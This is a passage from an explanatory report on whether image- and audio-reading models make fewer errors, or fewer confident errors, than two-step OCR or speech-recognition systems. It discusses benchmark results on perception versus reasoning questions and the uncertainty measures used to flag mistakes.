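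Kuan and colleagues also compared perception with reasoning, which matters more for misheard speech. On the MMSU benchmark, the models answered 41–45% of the perception questions correctly, compared with 69–79% of the reasoning questions. Sample agreement was also worse at finding perception errors, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for reasoning errors. One likely reason is that a model often mishears a recording the same way in every sample. However, self-checking showed the opposite pattern on another benchmark.

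The best measure also depends on the kind of failure. For Audio Flamingo 3, self-checking had an AUROC of 0.89 on a test that included unanswerable questions, but only 0.44, which is worse than chance, on a test of whether models invent sounds.

### Fewer errors or fewer confident errors?

The evidence suggests that models that read the page or hear the audio directly make fewer errors. Image-reading models made far fewer character errors on typical historical pages, and the Korean audio model kept more of its accuracy in noise. None of these comparisons measured confidence for both direct reading and a two-step system, so they don't show whether confident errors fell too.

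At −10 dB, the Korean audio model's exact-match score was 10 points higher than the two-step system's, so if both were equally confident, the audio model would be 10 points less overconfident. But working directly from the image or audio may mainly remove errors that were already easy to notice. Suppose a two-step system gives 100 wrong answers, 60 with high confidence and 40 with low confidence because the OCR text was visibly damaged. If an image-reading model corrects only those 40, it makes 40% fewer errors but still gives 60 wrong answers with high confidence.

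The invented names in the Uruguayan archive could make the result worse than that, since a conventional OCR engine would rarely produce them. Running such an engine as a second reader would catch many of them, even if its text has more errors overall. That is a good reason to use both the engine and the newer model on documents like invoices and prescriptions.
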